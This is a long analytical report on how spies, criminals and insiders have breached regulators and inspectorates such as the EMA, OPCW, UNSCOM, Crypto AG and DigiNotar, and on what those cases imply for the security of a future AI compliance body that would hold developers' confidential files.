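Before a company may sell a vaccine across the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam has to judge whether the vaccine is safe and works, and whether the factory can make every batch to the same standard. To do that, the agency needs the company's own trial results and production data, not the kind of oral summary that American banks would like to give their examiners. A company that wants to sell in the EU therefore has to hand over its trade secrets.

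In late 2020 the EMA was reviewing two covid-19 vaccines, one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech and the other from Moderna. On 9 December it announced that hackers had broken in. This case is closer to a break-in at an AI compliance body than the cases at Mercor, Deloitte or the bank regulators are, because one office held confidential files from rivals in a race that governments badly wanted finished and some wanted to win.

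### What was in the files

Both vaccines use mRNA, a fragile molecule that carries instructions for making a viral protein. A damaged strand may not work, so regulators check what share of the strands in a batch are intact. The British medical journal *The BMJ* reviewed the files that later leaked. According to its article *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), a senior EMA official wrote on 23 November 2020 that this share had fallen from around 78% in clinical trial batches to 55% in the proposed commercial ones. Nobody yet knew why, or what it meant for safety and efficacy. The agency sent Pfizer two "major objections" and many other questions. Two days later, another email reported that the latest batches were back at around 70–75%.

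Companies and regulators guard this kind of information closely. *The BMJ* asked Pfizer, Moderna, a third mRNA company called CureVac, and several regulators what percentage they considered acceptable. None gave a figure, and the regulators called it commercially confidential. A competitor would have wanted to know the regulators' threshold and how much trouble Pfizer was having meeting it. The agency's questions were as revealing as Pfizer's data, since they showed where experts with full access thought the product was weak.

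### How the attackers got past the login checks

The most detailed public account comes from the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research centre, summarises it. The attackers first emailed selected EMA employees, posing as their colleagues. Some were fooled, and malware that came with the emails let the attackers read the agency's email traffic.

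That alone didn't get them into the internal network, which also required a code from an app on the user's phone. But the attackers found an email with a zip file containing a token for a new user. Employees used such a token once, to link their phone to the system. The attackers used this one to link their own device, which let them generate valid codes. They hid their internet addresses and reportedly logged in unnoticed for more than a month.

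Deloitte and the OCC had left powerful accounts without a second login step. The EMA had one, but it apparently failed because someone sent what was needed to complete it over a channel the attackers were already reading. A compliance body would have to avoid such channels when enrolling a new inspector's devices, preferably by doing it in person.

Someone at the agency eventually noticed an employee's account logging in at odd hours, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). SecurityWeek reported that the agency's head, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee the attack had taken place over "the last couple of weeks", which is shorter than the month or more in the later account. She was speaking in the first days of the investigation, when an estimate is likely to understate a breach, as the OCC's early description of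 its own breach did.

Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna all acknowledged that the intruders had seen some of their documents, and said the breach hadn't exposed trial participants' identities, according to RAPS, an association for specialists in medical regulation. The same break-in therefore exposed documents from direct competitors. The EMA said the breach was limited to one IT application and that the attackers mainly sought data on covid-19 medicines and vaccines. A breach of one application can still be serious if that application holds the most sought-after files.

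The intruders seem to have wanted more than scientific data. A source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that they also looked for information about the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research. According to Engadget, *De Volkskrant*'s sources said the Russian intruders wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer vaccine and how much of it. The EMA didn't buy vaccines, so such details were presumably in its correspondence only by accident.

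### The leak and the word "manipulated"

On 12 January 2021 the agency confirmed that some of the stolen documents were on the internet. The documents, nearly 900 pages according to Health Policy Watch, appeared on two hacker forums, the English-language RaidForums and the Russian RuTor. Anonymous accounts also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world. The thieves gave the material away, whereas Lapsus$ put Mercor's data up for sale. This suggests that at least part of their aim was to embarrass someone.

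On 15 January the EMA announced that the hackers had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later it explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined selected data from different users, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, added their own titles, and left some documents incomplete.

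This is milder than the first statement suggested, since the agency did not say that anyone had rewritten an email or invented a number. Later summaries, including CCDCOE's, call the documents "altered", which can suggest forged text. The hackers may not have needed to forge anything, because the emails were from the middle of a review, when the assessors' job was to find problems. Someone who read only the November emails would have seen the objections without the answers that satisfied the agency in December.

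One of the emails, from 19 November, described a call with the European Commission as "rather tense, sometimes even a little unpleasant", according to Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed*, which cites *Le Monde*. The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money examined the files and reported that the agency had felt heavy pressure from the Commission to approve the vaccine quickly. But it found that the documents didn't show whether any question had gone unanswered, or whether the pressure had affected how long the review took. The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analyst's note from late January 2021, summarises these findings.

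### Why the agency found it hard to answer

An integrity attack is unusually damaging to a regulator because hardly anyone can check a regulator's work. People who accept a vaccine trust the agency to have read the trial data honestly rather than reading it themselves, and a leak that makes the review look rushed can weaken that trust even if the agency's decision is correct.

The obvious defence against a misleading extract is to publish the whole file. Follow the Money complained that the EMA, citing the police investigation, wouldn't show how the hackers had manipulated the documents. Even without the investigation, the agency would have had difficulty publishing the complete file, because it contained Pfizer's secrets. A compliance body accused of being lenient with one AI developer could likewise be unable to clear itself without exposing that developer's secrets.

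The public didn't have to rely entirely on the reviewers whose emails had leaked, because the EMA publishes its scientific assessments of the vaccines it approves and an official laboratory in one of the member states independently tests each batch. Nobody has yet set up an equivalent second check for AI inspections, and developers would probably resist one because they would have to show their secrets to another organisation.

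The leak seems to have done little harm to public trust at first, at least in the Netherlands. The Dutch analyst found that conspiracy-minded groups had shared the news eagerly and then moved on, while more people were becoming willing to be vaccinated. But the analyst thought it was too early to rule out an effect, because the hackers had published only part of what they took and might save the rest for a useful moment, such as the expected approval of AstraZeneca's vaccine. The files have stayed in use. *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a later review critical of the vaccines, lists the fall from 78% to 55% among the technology's problems.

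Rival AI developers would be harder to reassure than the Dutch public. They would have the expertise to read leaked inspection emails closely, and each would already half expect the others to be getting easier treatment.

The EMA's attackers could make an approval look bad, but no one has reported that they could issue one. A hacker gained that kind of power in 2011 by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates web browsers use to check that a site is what it claims to be. The hacker got into its outer web servers on 17 June and its secure network on 1 July (iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*), and used its systems to create 531 false certificates, including one for Google (iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*). Someone used false certificates to eavesdrop on people in Iran for about two months, and up to 300,000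 users may have been affected, according to *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. DigiNotar detected an intrusion on 19 July, but the hacker had deleted parts of the logs that would have revealed more about the false certificates (International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*). DigiNotar's business depended on its signature, and browsers could no longer distinguish its real signatures from false ones. By 20 September it had filed for bankruptcy. A compliance body that signs its verdicts would have to guard its signing key as carefully as the developers' files.

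### How firm the attribution is

German broadcasters and NOS were already reporting in December 2020 that a foreign government was suspected. In March 2021 *De Volkskrant*, citing sources close to the investigation, reported that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies had both attacked the EMA, and Reuters (2021) carried the story worldwide. Gizmodo adds that the Chinese operation reportedly came in the first half of 2020, through a German university, and the Russian one later that year.

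The report is worth taking seriously mainly because it is detailed. In December nobody outside the investigation could explain how the intruders had got past the second login step, and the report's account of an intercepted token explains it well. Whoever told the newspaper about the token probably knew the case from the inside. The files were also distributed for free, which fits a state better than a criminal gang.

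But a source who knows how the attackers got in may not know who they were, especially since they had hidden their addresses. The many later articles don't help, since they repeat the same newspaper's anonymous sources. The appearance of the files on a Russian forum proves little, because people outside Russia can post there. The Dutch analyst wrote in January that nobody could yet say with certainty who was responsible, and the EMA's annual report for 2021 still named no culprit. In the Treasury case, by contrast, the US government publicly named and sanctioned an individual hacker.

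The case against Russia is therefore plausible but unproven. The case against China is weaker, because the public reports say when and how Chinese spies got in but little about what they took, and the agency's updates describe only one attack. If the newspaper was right about both, two competing powers broke into the same regulator within a year, and the agency told the public about only one of the breaches.

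### What the theft changed

The theft didn't delay the approvals. The EMA recommended Pfizer's vaccine on 21 December and Moderna's on 6 January, before the dates it had promised, 29 December and 12 January. The pressure to approve the vaccines quickly was so great that the theft was unlikely to slow the process.

Companies also kept submitting vaccines to the EMA. The timeline in the agency's 2021 annual report shows reviews of new vaccines from Sanofi and Novavax during the year after the theft. The companies whose files were stolen also applied again, Moderna to extend its vaccine to teenagers, and Pfizer and BioNTech to extend theirs to younger children. Unlike some large American banks after the OCC breach, the vaccine makers didn't pull back.

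The most likely explanation is that a vaccine maker needs the agency's approval, while a bank already has its licence and loses little by making its examiner wait for paper copies. An AI developer that couldn't release a model without a compliance body's approval would probably behave like Pfizer, but one whose model was already on sale would be freer to behave like the banks. The timeline doesn't show whether companies left more out of their filings after the theft, which would be a less visible way to protect themselves.

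The agency's cybersecurity insurance, bought in 2019, repaid everything it spent because of the attack. That amount does not include any losses to the vaccine makers.

The EMA strengthened its defences in 2021, but other EU bodies had weaknesses too. The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) surveyed 65 EU bodies and found that only 58% had an IT security strategy or plan approved by senior management. Among decentralised agencies, which include the EMA, the figure was 45%. The European Commission, which can now demand AI developers' documents, had a tool for checking its departments against 580 security controls, but only five departments were using it. The audit covers the period up to October 2021, so the Commission's security may have improved since.

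Any gain to competitors is the hardest effect of the theft to judge. Neither the agency's annual report nor *The BMJ*'s article names a company that used the files. Russia had its own vaccine to sell abroad, and CCDCOE suggests that a list of Pfizer's buyers and the amounts they were buying could have helped it do so. Other vaccine makers could read the leaked pages without having stolen anything. But the leak may have left out the pages most useful to a competitor, since a thief who planned to use a document had good reason not to publish it.

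## Weapons inspectorates that states spied on and spied through

In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught hackers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with their equipment in the car. The evidence of who was responsible is therefore much firmer than for the EMA break-in, where nobody has publicly proved who did it. The OPCW does much the same job that an AI compliance body would do. It checks that the 193 countries in the Chemical Weapons Convention keep their promise not to make or hold such weapons. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical factories, so they see the secrets of countries that often distrust one another.

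### The car behind the headquarters

Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked a rental car at the Marriott Hotel, which backs on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They hid a laptop and an antenna in the back of the car, DutchNews.nl (2018) reports. The equipment could intercept and manipulate Wi-Fi traffic, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018). On 13 April 2018, while the officers were preparing to enter the OPCW's network, the Dutch military intelligence service stopped them and escorted them out of the country. The officers left the equipment behind. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the trip a "routine visit".

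Hackers don't usually need to be near their target. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, these hackers' colleagues in Russia would first try to steal logins with deceptive emails, and a team travelled if that failed or if the stolen account couldn't open the right files. The department charged the four men and three others in October 2018, and the charges remain accusations.

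According to those charges, members of the team had previously targeted anti-doping officials. In September 2016, two of them took over the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne during an anti-doping conference and broke into the laptop of a senior Canadian official staying there. Others then used the stolen login to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada. AI inspectors would also travel often, so spies could target them at hotels instead of attacking a well-defended office.

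The GRU allegedly published what it stole from the anti-doping bodies under the name of an invented activist group. The leaks exposed private or medical information about some 250 athletes. The hackers had changed some of the documents, and they contacted about 186 reporters to promote the leaks. According to the US charges, the aim was to discredit the officials who had exposed Russia's doping programme, so this was an attack on inspectors' credibility four years before the EMA leak.

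The motive in The Hague is less certain. In *Minister for Europe statement*, Britain's Europe minister, Alan Duncan, pointed out that the OPCW was then checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent used in Salisbury on Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter. It was also about to examine an attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The four officers planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. They may have wanted to know what the inspectors would conclude, or to find something that would embarrass the inspectors.

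Russia obtained at least one confidential result anyway. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, a commentator's account of the disputes at the OPCW, Lavrov publicly quoted the Spiez laboratory's report on the Salisbury samples to suggest that a different poison, BZ, might have been involved. The OPCW replied that the traces came from a control sample it had prepared to test the laboratories' accuracy. As with the EMA's emails, a genuine document misled people who couldn't see the rest of the file. Nobody has publicly explained how Russia got the report.

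The OPCW did not catch the GRU team itself. Its statement (2018) noted that the Netherlands, as host country, is responsible for protecting the headquarters. DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that Ank Bijleveld, the Dutch defence minister, gave much of the credit to cooperation at home and with foreign intelligence services. An inspectorate can encrypt its files and train its staff, but it relies on states to run counter-intelligence and expel spies.

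A host's protection has limits, though. In May, a month after the expulsions, GRU hackers working from Russia sent OPCW staff emails impersonating the Swiss authorities, according to Duncan. The Dutch also had their own reasons to act against the GRU, which had spied on Malaysia's investigation into the downing of flight MH17, a disaster that killed 196 Dutch citizens. A host might be slower to act against an ally's spies, and seems very unlikely to act against its own.

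### How the OPCW protects secrets

The OPCW has had rules against leaks since it opened in 1997. Countries would hardly have accepted intrusive inspections without some limit on what inspectors could learn and keep, so its founding treaty includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under the annex, inspectors may request only what they need to judge compliance and must not record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up there.

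A policy last revised by the OPCW (2017) turns these principles into procedures. It treats almost anything as a possible source of information, including an inspector's clothes and the dust in a filter. Under what is called managed access, the inspected country can point out equipment or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons, and negotiate what each inspector may see, both before and during a visit. Inspectors may have to change their clothes or keep belongings outside. They may also have to clean their instruments before leaving, or leave them behind if nothing else works.

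The inspected country still has to show that it is complying, and it can't keep a relevant fact out of the findings by calling it secret. An AI inspection would need the same rule, but it would be harder to stop inspectors from carrying secrets off the site, because a laptop can hold much more information than the dust on a shoe.

Information that does leave the site gets one of three classifications:

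| Level | Harm a leak could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a country or a company | Routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished production methods |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, detailed customer lists |

The country that supplies a document to the OPCW chooses its classification level. If an inspector learns something sensitive and nobody has specified a level, it is treated as Highly Protected until the country decides otherwise. Classification has no end date unless the country sets one, and the OPCW can't lift it without the country's written consent. These rules protect countries from early release, but they don't require anyone to delete old files. The policy provides for destroying records but sets no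 general deadline.

OPCW staff may read confidential files only if their work requires it, whatever their seniority. They need written permission each time they access Highly Protected material. The OPCW gives a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read about its sites. It must record who opened each confidential file and when, and a senior colleague must normally approve any copy of a Highly Protected document. Where possible, files identify factories by code instead of name.

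The OPCW's rules address the weakness at Deloitte and the OCC, where one administrator's account could open other people's mailboxes. Its policy requires its computer systems to separate users' files and log what users do, and requires regular audits of those logs. It also puts classified material on a dedicated network, with restricted access to the servers and supervised repairs. Outsiders can't check how well the network follows the policy.

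The OPCW also exchanges classified files with governments, through an electronic system called Secure Information Exchange. In 2025 it widened the range of classified information it could send this way (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW (2026) says it regularly updates the system and audits its security. The system is presumably safer than email, where the EMA and the OCC had breaches, but the OPCW has to defend it too.

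The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to share countries' declarations of their chemical activities with every member so that they can check on one another. An intelligence service whose government has joined the treaty can therefore read its rivals' declarations lawfully, and a thief can look for the least careful of 193 recipients. An AI compliance body could avoid this by telling rivals only whether a promise was being kept, but they would then have to trust its judgement more than the OPCW's members trust the OPCW's.

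OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, and the treaty's ban on disclosing secrets continues after they leave. If someone breaks the rules, the director-general can discipline them and, in a serious case, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. Former staff can lose financial entitlements or any chance of being rehired. The treaty also says the OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches, so it would not be liable to a company whose process an inspector had sold.

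Disputes between a country and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission tries to mediate. Its recommendations are not binding, but two countries in dispute can agree in advance to accept its ruling. According to the OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the commission to settle a dispute by May 2016, after 19 years. Its members were practising on an exercise instead. The commission was still holding annual meetings in October 2025 (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

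The commission may be idle because the OPCW keeps secrets well. It may also be idle because countries don't know when their secrets have leaked, or would rather not describe them to its 20 members.

### The leak over Douma

In May 2018 the OPCW's deputy head assured the commission that countries' information was "fully protected at all times" (OPCW, 2018). Three months later an OPCW inspector began working secretly with university professors. He gave them a USB stick containing Highly Protected files.

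The files concerned Douma, where many people had died in an attack on 7 April and investigators had found two gas cylinders. If the cylinders had fallen from the air, the Syrian government was almost certainly responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft. Syria and its ally Russia said insurgents had staged the scene. The inspector came to think that someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand, and wrote an assessment saying so.

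The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how a man it calls Inspector A got around the rules. His team leader had told him not to contact outsiders, but he met outside professors while on leave, exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account and let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them. He also got written permission from a senior official, who didn't know about the team leader's order, by promising to share only public material.

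In May 2019 the assessment appeared on the website of a group critical of the OPCW's findings. The investigators interviewed 29 people but couldn't establish who had sent it to the group. Inspector A had shown it to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it, and refused to name them. A second former inspector had kept discussing Highly Protected matters with staff after leaving. Neither man cooperated with the inquiry.

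The regime's main protections did little to stop this. Inspector A had a legitimate reason to see the files because the OPCW had assigned him to inventory the confidential information about the cylinders. The investigators found the classified material when they examined the USB stick afterwards. Nothing in their report suggests that an access log or alarm had alerted anyone before the assessment appeared online.

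The two men's supporters, including Russia and Syria, regard them as whistleblowers. A document circulated at the United Nations (2020) records a speaker who rejected that label but said the Douma team had serious misgivings by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had happened. The OPCW responds that the two inspectors saw only part of the evidence, since most of the analysis came later. It has stood by its conclusion that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, was used, and in 2023 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders.

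Whoever was right about the cylinders, the leak gave critics an official-looking document to use against the verdict, and no state had to hack anything to get it. The OPCW responded with compulsory training and a yearly statement from staff that they understood their obligations. Training helps people who break the rules by mistake, but it probably does less to stop an inspector who knows the rules and thinks the organisation is getting an important finding wrong.

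AI inspectors will disagree too, especially when the evidence is as hard to interpret as a model's behaviour. Some who leak over a disagreement may even be right. A compliance body that let dissenters record their objections, and had someone independent examine them, might prevent a few leaks that security measures would not.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The OPCW's regime is designed mainly to keep secrets from people with no right to them. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, had a different problem. The United States, one of its most important helpers, used its inspections to spy.

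The UN Security Council set up UNSCOM after the Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It had few experts of its own, so governments lent it theirs and usually kept paying their salaries. The United States also supplied a U-2 reconnaissance plane. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and would probably have found much less without this help.

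Iraq also hid documents and equipment and moved them when inspectors approached. By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was using radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units it suspected of doing this. Those units also helped guard Saddam Hussein, so a recording that inspectors used to track a lorry full of files might also reveal his location to American planners. No rule about requesting only relevant information could separate these uses.

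In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. The New York Times then reported that US officials had acknowledged placing American spies on the inspection teams. Scott Ritter, a former US marine who had led much of UNSCOM's work against concealment, said American agencies had taken over the listening operation in 1998 and from then on chose which results to pass back.

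Barton Gellman described another operation in the Washington Post that March. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi weapons sites sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. According to Gellman's sources in the US government, American technicians working on the system had hidden antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's leaders reportedly knew nothing about it.

Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, denied that it had spied for anyone and said he had accepted governments' help only for disarmament. US officials said they had been helping UNSCOM uncover what Iraq was hiding. The UN secretary-general's spokesman said the UN had no evidence for the allegations. These answers are compatible with much of what the newspapers reported, because an operation can serve both disarmament and espionage, and Butler couldn't have ruled out spying through antennas he hadn't been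 told about.

Rolf Ekéus, who chaired UNSCOM before Butler, was more critical. In 2002 he told Swedish radio that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for purposes beyond their mandate, including finding out where Saddam Hussein was.

The claim that American intelligence exploited UNSCOM's eavesdropping is fairly strong because people with different loyalties described it. Ritter had quarrelled bitterly with Washington before he resigned in 1998, but Ekéus had no obvious grievance. The claim about the hidden antennas depends more on anonymous officials, though these officials, not Iraq, described what their own government had done.

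Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often as an excuse for obstructing them. The reports showed that the accusation was partly true. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors had left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, so the reports didn't end the inspections. But they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, and it never did. A similar scandal would give an AI developer that was breaking its promises an excuse to obstruct its inspectors.

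### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC recruited inspectors from a broader range of countries than UNSCOM had, employed them as UN staff, and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. Its chairman, Hans Blix, let governments tell UNMOVIC where to look but would not have it collect information for them in return.

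UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. It made more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the invading forces later found none either. So independence doesn't seem to have made the inspectors less accurate, although less than four months of inspections is limited evidence.

The one-way rule gives intelligence services less reason to share their best leads, because they get nothing back. In December 2002 Blix publicly asked the United States and Britain to share more of what they knew. An AI compliance body would face the same difficulty if it needed a government's help to detect a secret training run.

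UNMOVIC had no scandal like UNSCOM's, but in 2004 Blix told the Guardian he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home before the war. He had no proof. If he was right, the United States had gone back to spying on the inspectorate once it could no longer use it to gather intelligence.

UNSCOM's staffing problem would be worse for an AI compliance body. Very few people know how to inspect the training of a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer. If a developer lent its engineers to the compliance body and kept paying them, rivals would reasonably wonder whom they were working for. Employing the engineers directly would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an intelligence service could still approach them later or appeal to their patriotism.

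Equipment also needs checking. Rivals might let the body install devices in data centres to measure how much computing power each training run uses. Whoever built the devices could hide spying equipment in them, as the Americans reportedly did with the camera system in Iraq.

### Owned by one side

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never became customers. Later in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry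 found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. Switzerland had counter-intelligence officers, as the Netherlands did in 2018, but the Swiss officers kept the operation secret.

Encryption, access rules and guards help protect a compliance body from outsiders. They help much less against a government that has recruited an inspector, lent the body its staff or bought the company that makes its equipment, because that government already has authorised access. Buying stronger encryption from Crypto AG, for example, would not have protected its customers. Rivals choosing a compliance body would need to know who owns it, who pays its staff, who makes its equipment and which government could force it to hand over files.

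One side's control of a compliance body can be a problem even when it isn't secret. A Chinese developer could decide against sending its training records to CAISI because CAISI is a US government agency, and an American developer would feel the same about an agency in Beijing.

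## What the cases have in common, and whether one body is riskier than several

Spies, criminals and insiders have reached confidential material at suppliers, auditors, regulators and inspectorates in different ways. The table compares thirteen of the main incidents, excluding the AI evaluators' own lapses and the disputed claims about Delve.

| Case | Way in | Time undetected | Attacker | Material | Effect |
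|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Web servers, then the secure network | About a month | Unidentified hacker | Certificate-signing system | 531 false certificates, then bankruptcy |
| SEC, 2016 | Weak identity checks | Up to five months | Criminal hacker and traders | Unpublished earnings | At least $4.1 million in illegal profits, allegedly |
| Deloitte, 2016–17 | Administrator's password | About five months | Unknown | Clients' email | No client known to have left |
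| OPCW, April 2018 | Wi-Fi, from a parked car | Stopped before entry | Russian military intelligence | None | Four officers expelled |
| OPCW, 2018–19 | Inspector's authorised access | About nine months | Insider | Files on the Douma attack | Lasting dispute over the verdict |
| UNSCOM, 1990s | Equipment and staff on loan | Unclear | US intelligence, reportedly | Iraqi military communications | Inspectors never returned |
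| EMA, 2020 | Deceptive emails, intercepted token | Over a month, reportedly | Russia, reportedly | Vaccine makers' files | Misleading leak, no delay to approvals |
| PwC and EY, 2023 | Flaw in MOVEit | Unclear | Clop gang | Clients' files | No client known to have left |
| OCC, 2023–25 | Administrator account | About 21 months | Unknown | Bank supervisors' email | Three big banks stopped sending files electronically |
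| CISA, 2024 | Remote-access device | Three days | Unknown | Chemical plants' security plans | No known theft |
| Treasury, 2024 | Supplier's stolen key | Unclear | Chinese state hackers, according to the US | Sanctions and investment files | US sanctions on a hacker |
| Vanta, 2025 | Its own programming error | Four days | None | Customers' security records | Some customers saw others' data |
| Mercor, 2026 | Stolen login, after an attack on shared software | Up to a week | Criminal gangs | Contractors' files, some client information | Meta left, revenue grew |

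### Patterns and exceptions

Most of the outside attackers used a login, token or key that the system accepted as genuine, or came in through a product the victim had bought or downloaded. At Mercor and the Treasury, they did both. Some were clearly skilled, but few of these break-ins appear to have cost anywhere near the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading intelligence service.

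The material that caused the most trouble was often outside the system meant to protect it. Attackers obtained email from Deloitte, the OCC and the EMA, and test filings from the SEC.

Outsiders were often the first to notice a problem. Microsoft told the OCC, BeyondTrust warned the Treasury, a customer alerted Vanta, and Dutch intelligence caught the team outside the OPCW. This complicates the usual advice to isolate sensitive networks. Isolation gives attackers fewer ways in, but it also means that no outside company such as Microsoft is monitoring the network.

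When an organisation lost clients' files, it usually lost those of several clients at once, but rarely those of every client. Deloitte counted six affected clients out of the roughly 350 whose email was on the server.

Each of these patterns has exceptions. CISA's intruder found only encrypted files. Intruders stole the EMA's files despite a second login step, and the Douma leak did not require a break-in. Most clients stayed with organisations that had lost their secrets, though Meta and some large banks pulled back. DigiNotar is the only organisation on the list that went bankrupt, and the only one whose attacker is known to have issued false documents in its name.

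### Why the list can't give the odds

These cases are much better evidence of how breaches happen than of how often they happen. An incident gets onto the list only if it was noticed and made public. Criminals usually give themselves away when they use or sell what they took, but spies don't have to, so quiet espionage is probably under-represented. Crypto AG's customers, for example, did not learn who owned the company for half a century.

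The list also exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it contains almost no organisations that kept their secrets. Many regulators and inspectorates may have gone decades without a serious breach, and so had no investigation report written about them. Without a count of those organisations, the thirteen incidents can't be used to estimate the yearly chance of a breach. The two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

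### The argument from key escrow

The worry about central stores of secrets is older than frontier AI. In the 1990s the US government wanted trusted third parties to be able to recover people's encryption keys, so that police with legal authority could read their messages. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven cryptographers and security researchers, set out the case against this approach, which became known as key escrow.

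They argue first that escrow adds a new way to reach the data, one the owner can't control. The third parties would then hold the keys to their customers' most valuable data. Stealing one key, or a small set, might open all of a company's data, so attackers could justify spending far more on the attempt. Each encrypted message would also have to carry information about where to find its key, which would help attackers choose a target.

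The staff, too, might abuse their access because of ideology, greed or blackmail, and a national police agency might use its access to help its own country's companies. Escrow also meant keeping keys that people would otherwise destroy at the end of a call, so the keys could be stolen later.

Most of the same researchers returned to the subject when governments revived the idea. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) cites a newer example, the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles personnel records for the US government. Many agencies relied on the office, so when hackers got in, those agencies lost sensitive data at once. The paper also cites Chinese hackers who got into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which Chinese agents the US government was watching.

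Much of this applies to an AI compliance body, especially the points about concentration, insiders and keeping material too long. But some of the worst problems with escrow came from what the police required. A third party had to answer requests within two hours, day or night, without telling the owner, and the requests could come from any of more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies. A compliance body would have a handful of clients and could take weeks over an inspection, which the developer would know about and could watch.

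In their 1997 paper, Abelson and colleagues compared systems with third-party access to systems without it. They said that the problems with such access arise whether the system is centralised or widely distributed. Their argument therefore counts against five auditors as well as one compliance body, and it doesn't settle which is worse.

They did think one kind of third party was much less dangerous. A certification authority, such as DigiNotar, never learns its users' secret keys, so a thief who stole the authority's own key could only forge certificates. DigiNotar's collapse, 14 years after the paper, showed how much harm forgery alone can do. A compliance body that signed its verdicts would face this risk as well as the risk of holding other people's secrets.

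### The reply from pooled defence

The usual reply is that one well-defended store can be safer than many poorly defended ones. Catteddu and Hogben (2009) made this case in *Cloud Computing*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, when companies were starting to move their data to large shared providers. Security measures, including guards and locked doors, cost less per customer at scale, so the same money buys better protection. A large provider can also fix a flaw everywhere at once.

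Catteddu and Hogben didn't think this removed the problem. They called economies of scale both a friend and a foe, since so much data in one place attracts attackers. They judged malicious insiders less likely than some other threats but potentially far more damaging. ENISA's later *The double-edged sword of Cloud computing in Critical Information Infrastructure Protection* adds that keeping copies in several data centres doesn't protect against a thief who exploits a software flaw.

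The strongest reason to have a single body do AI inspections is probably the shortage of security engineers who know how to defend against an intelligence service. Five small auditors would be competing for them. A single body would also find it easier to get help from a government, as the OPCW did from the Dutch, and could afford to have someone watching its network all night.

The cases give only limited support to this hope. Deloitte had the money and expertise for good security, and still lost control of its email. Scale makes good security affordable, but doesn't ensure that an organization will buy it and use it.

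There is also a limit to how much security money can buy. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a large program with a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one a year. A defender with 10 million hours will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%. On his own figures it should be about 1%, which strengthens his point.

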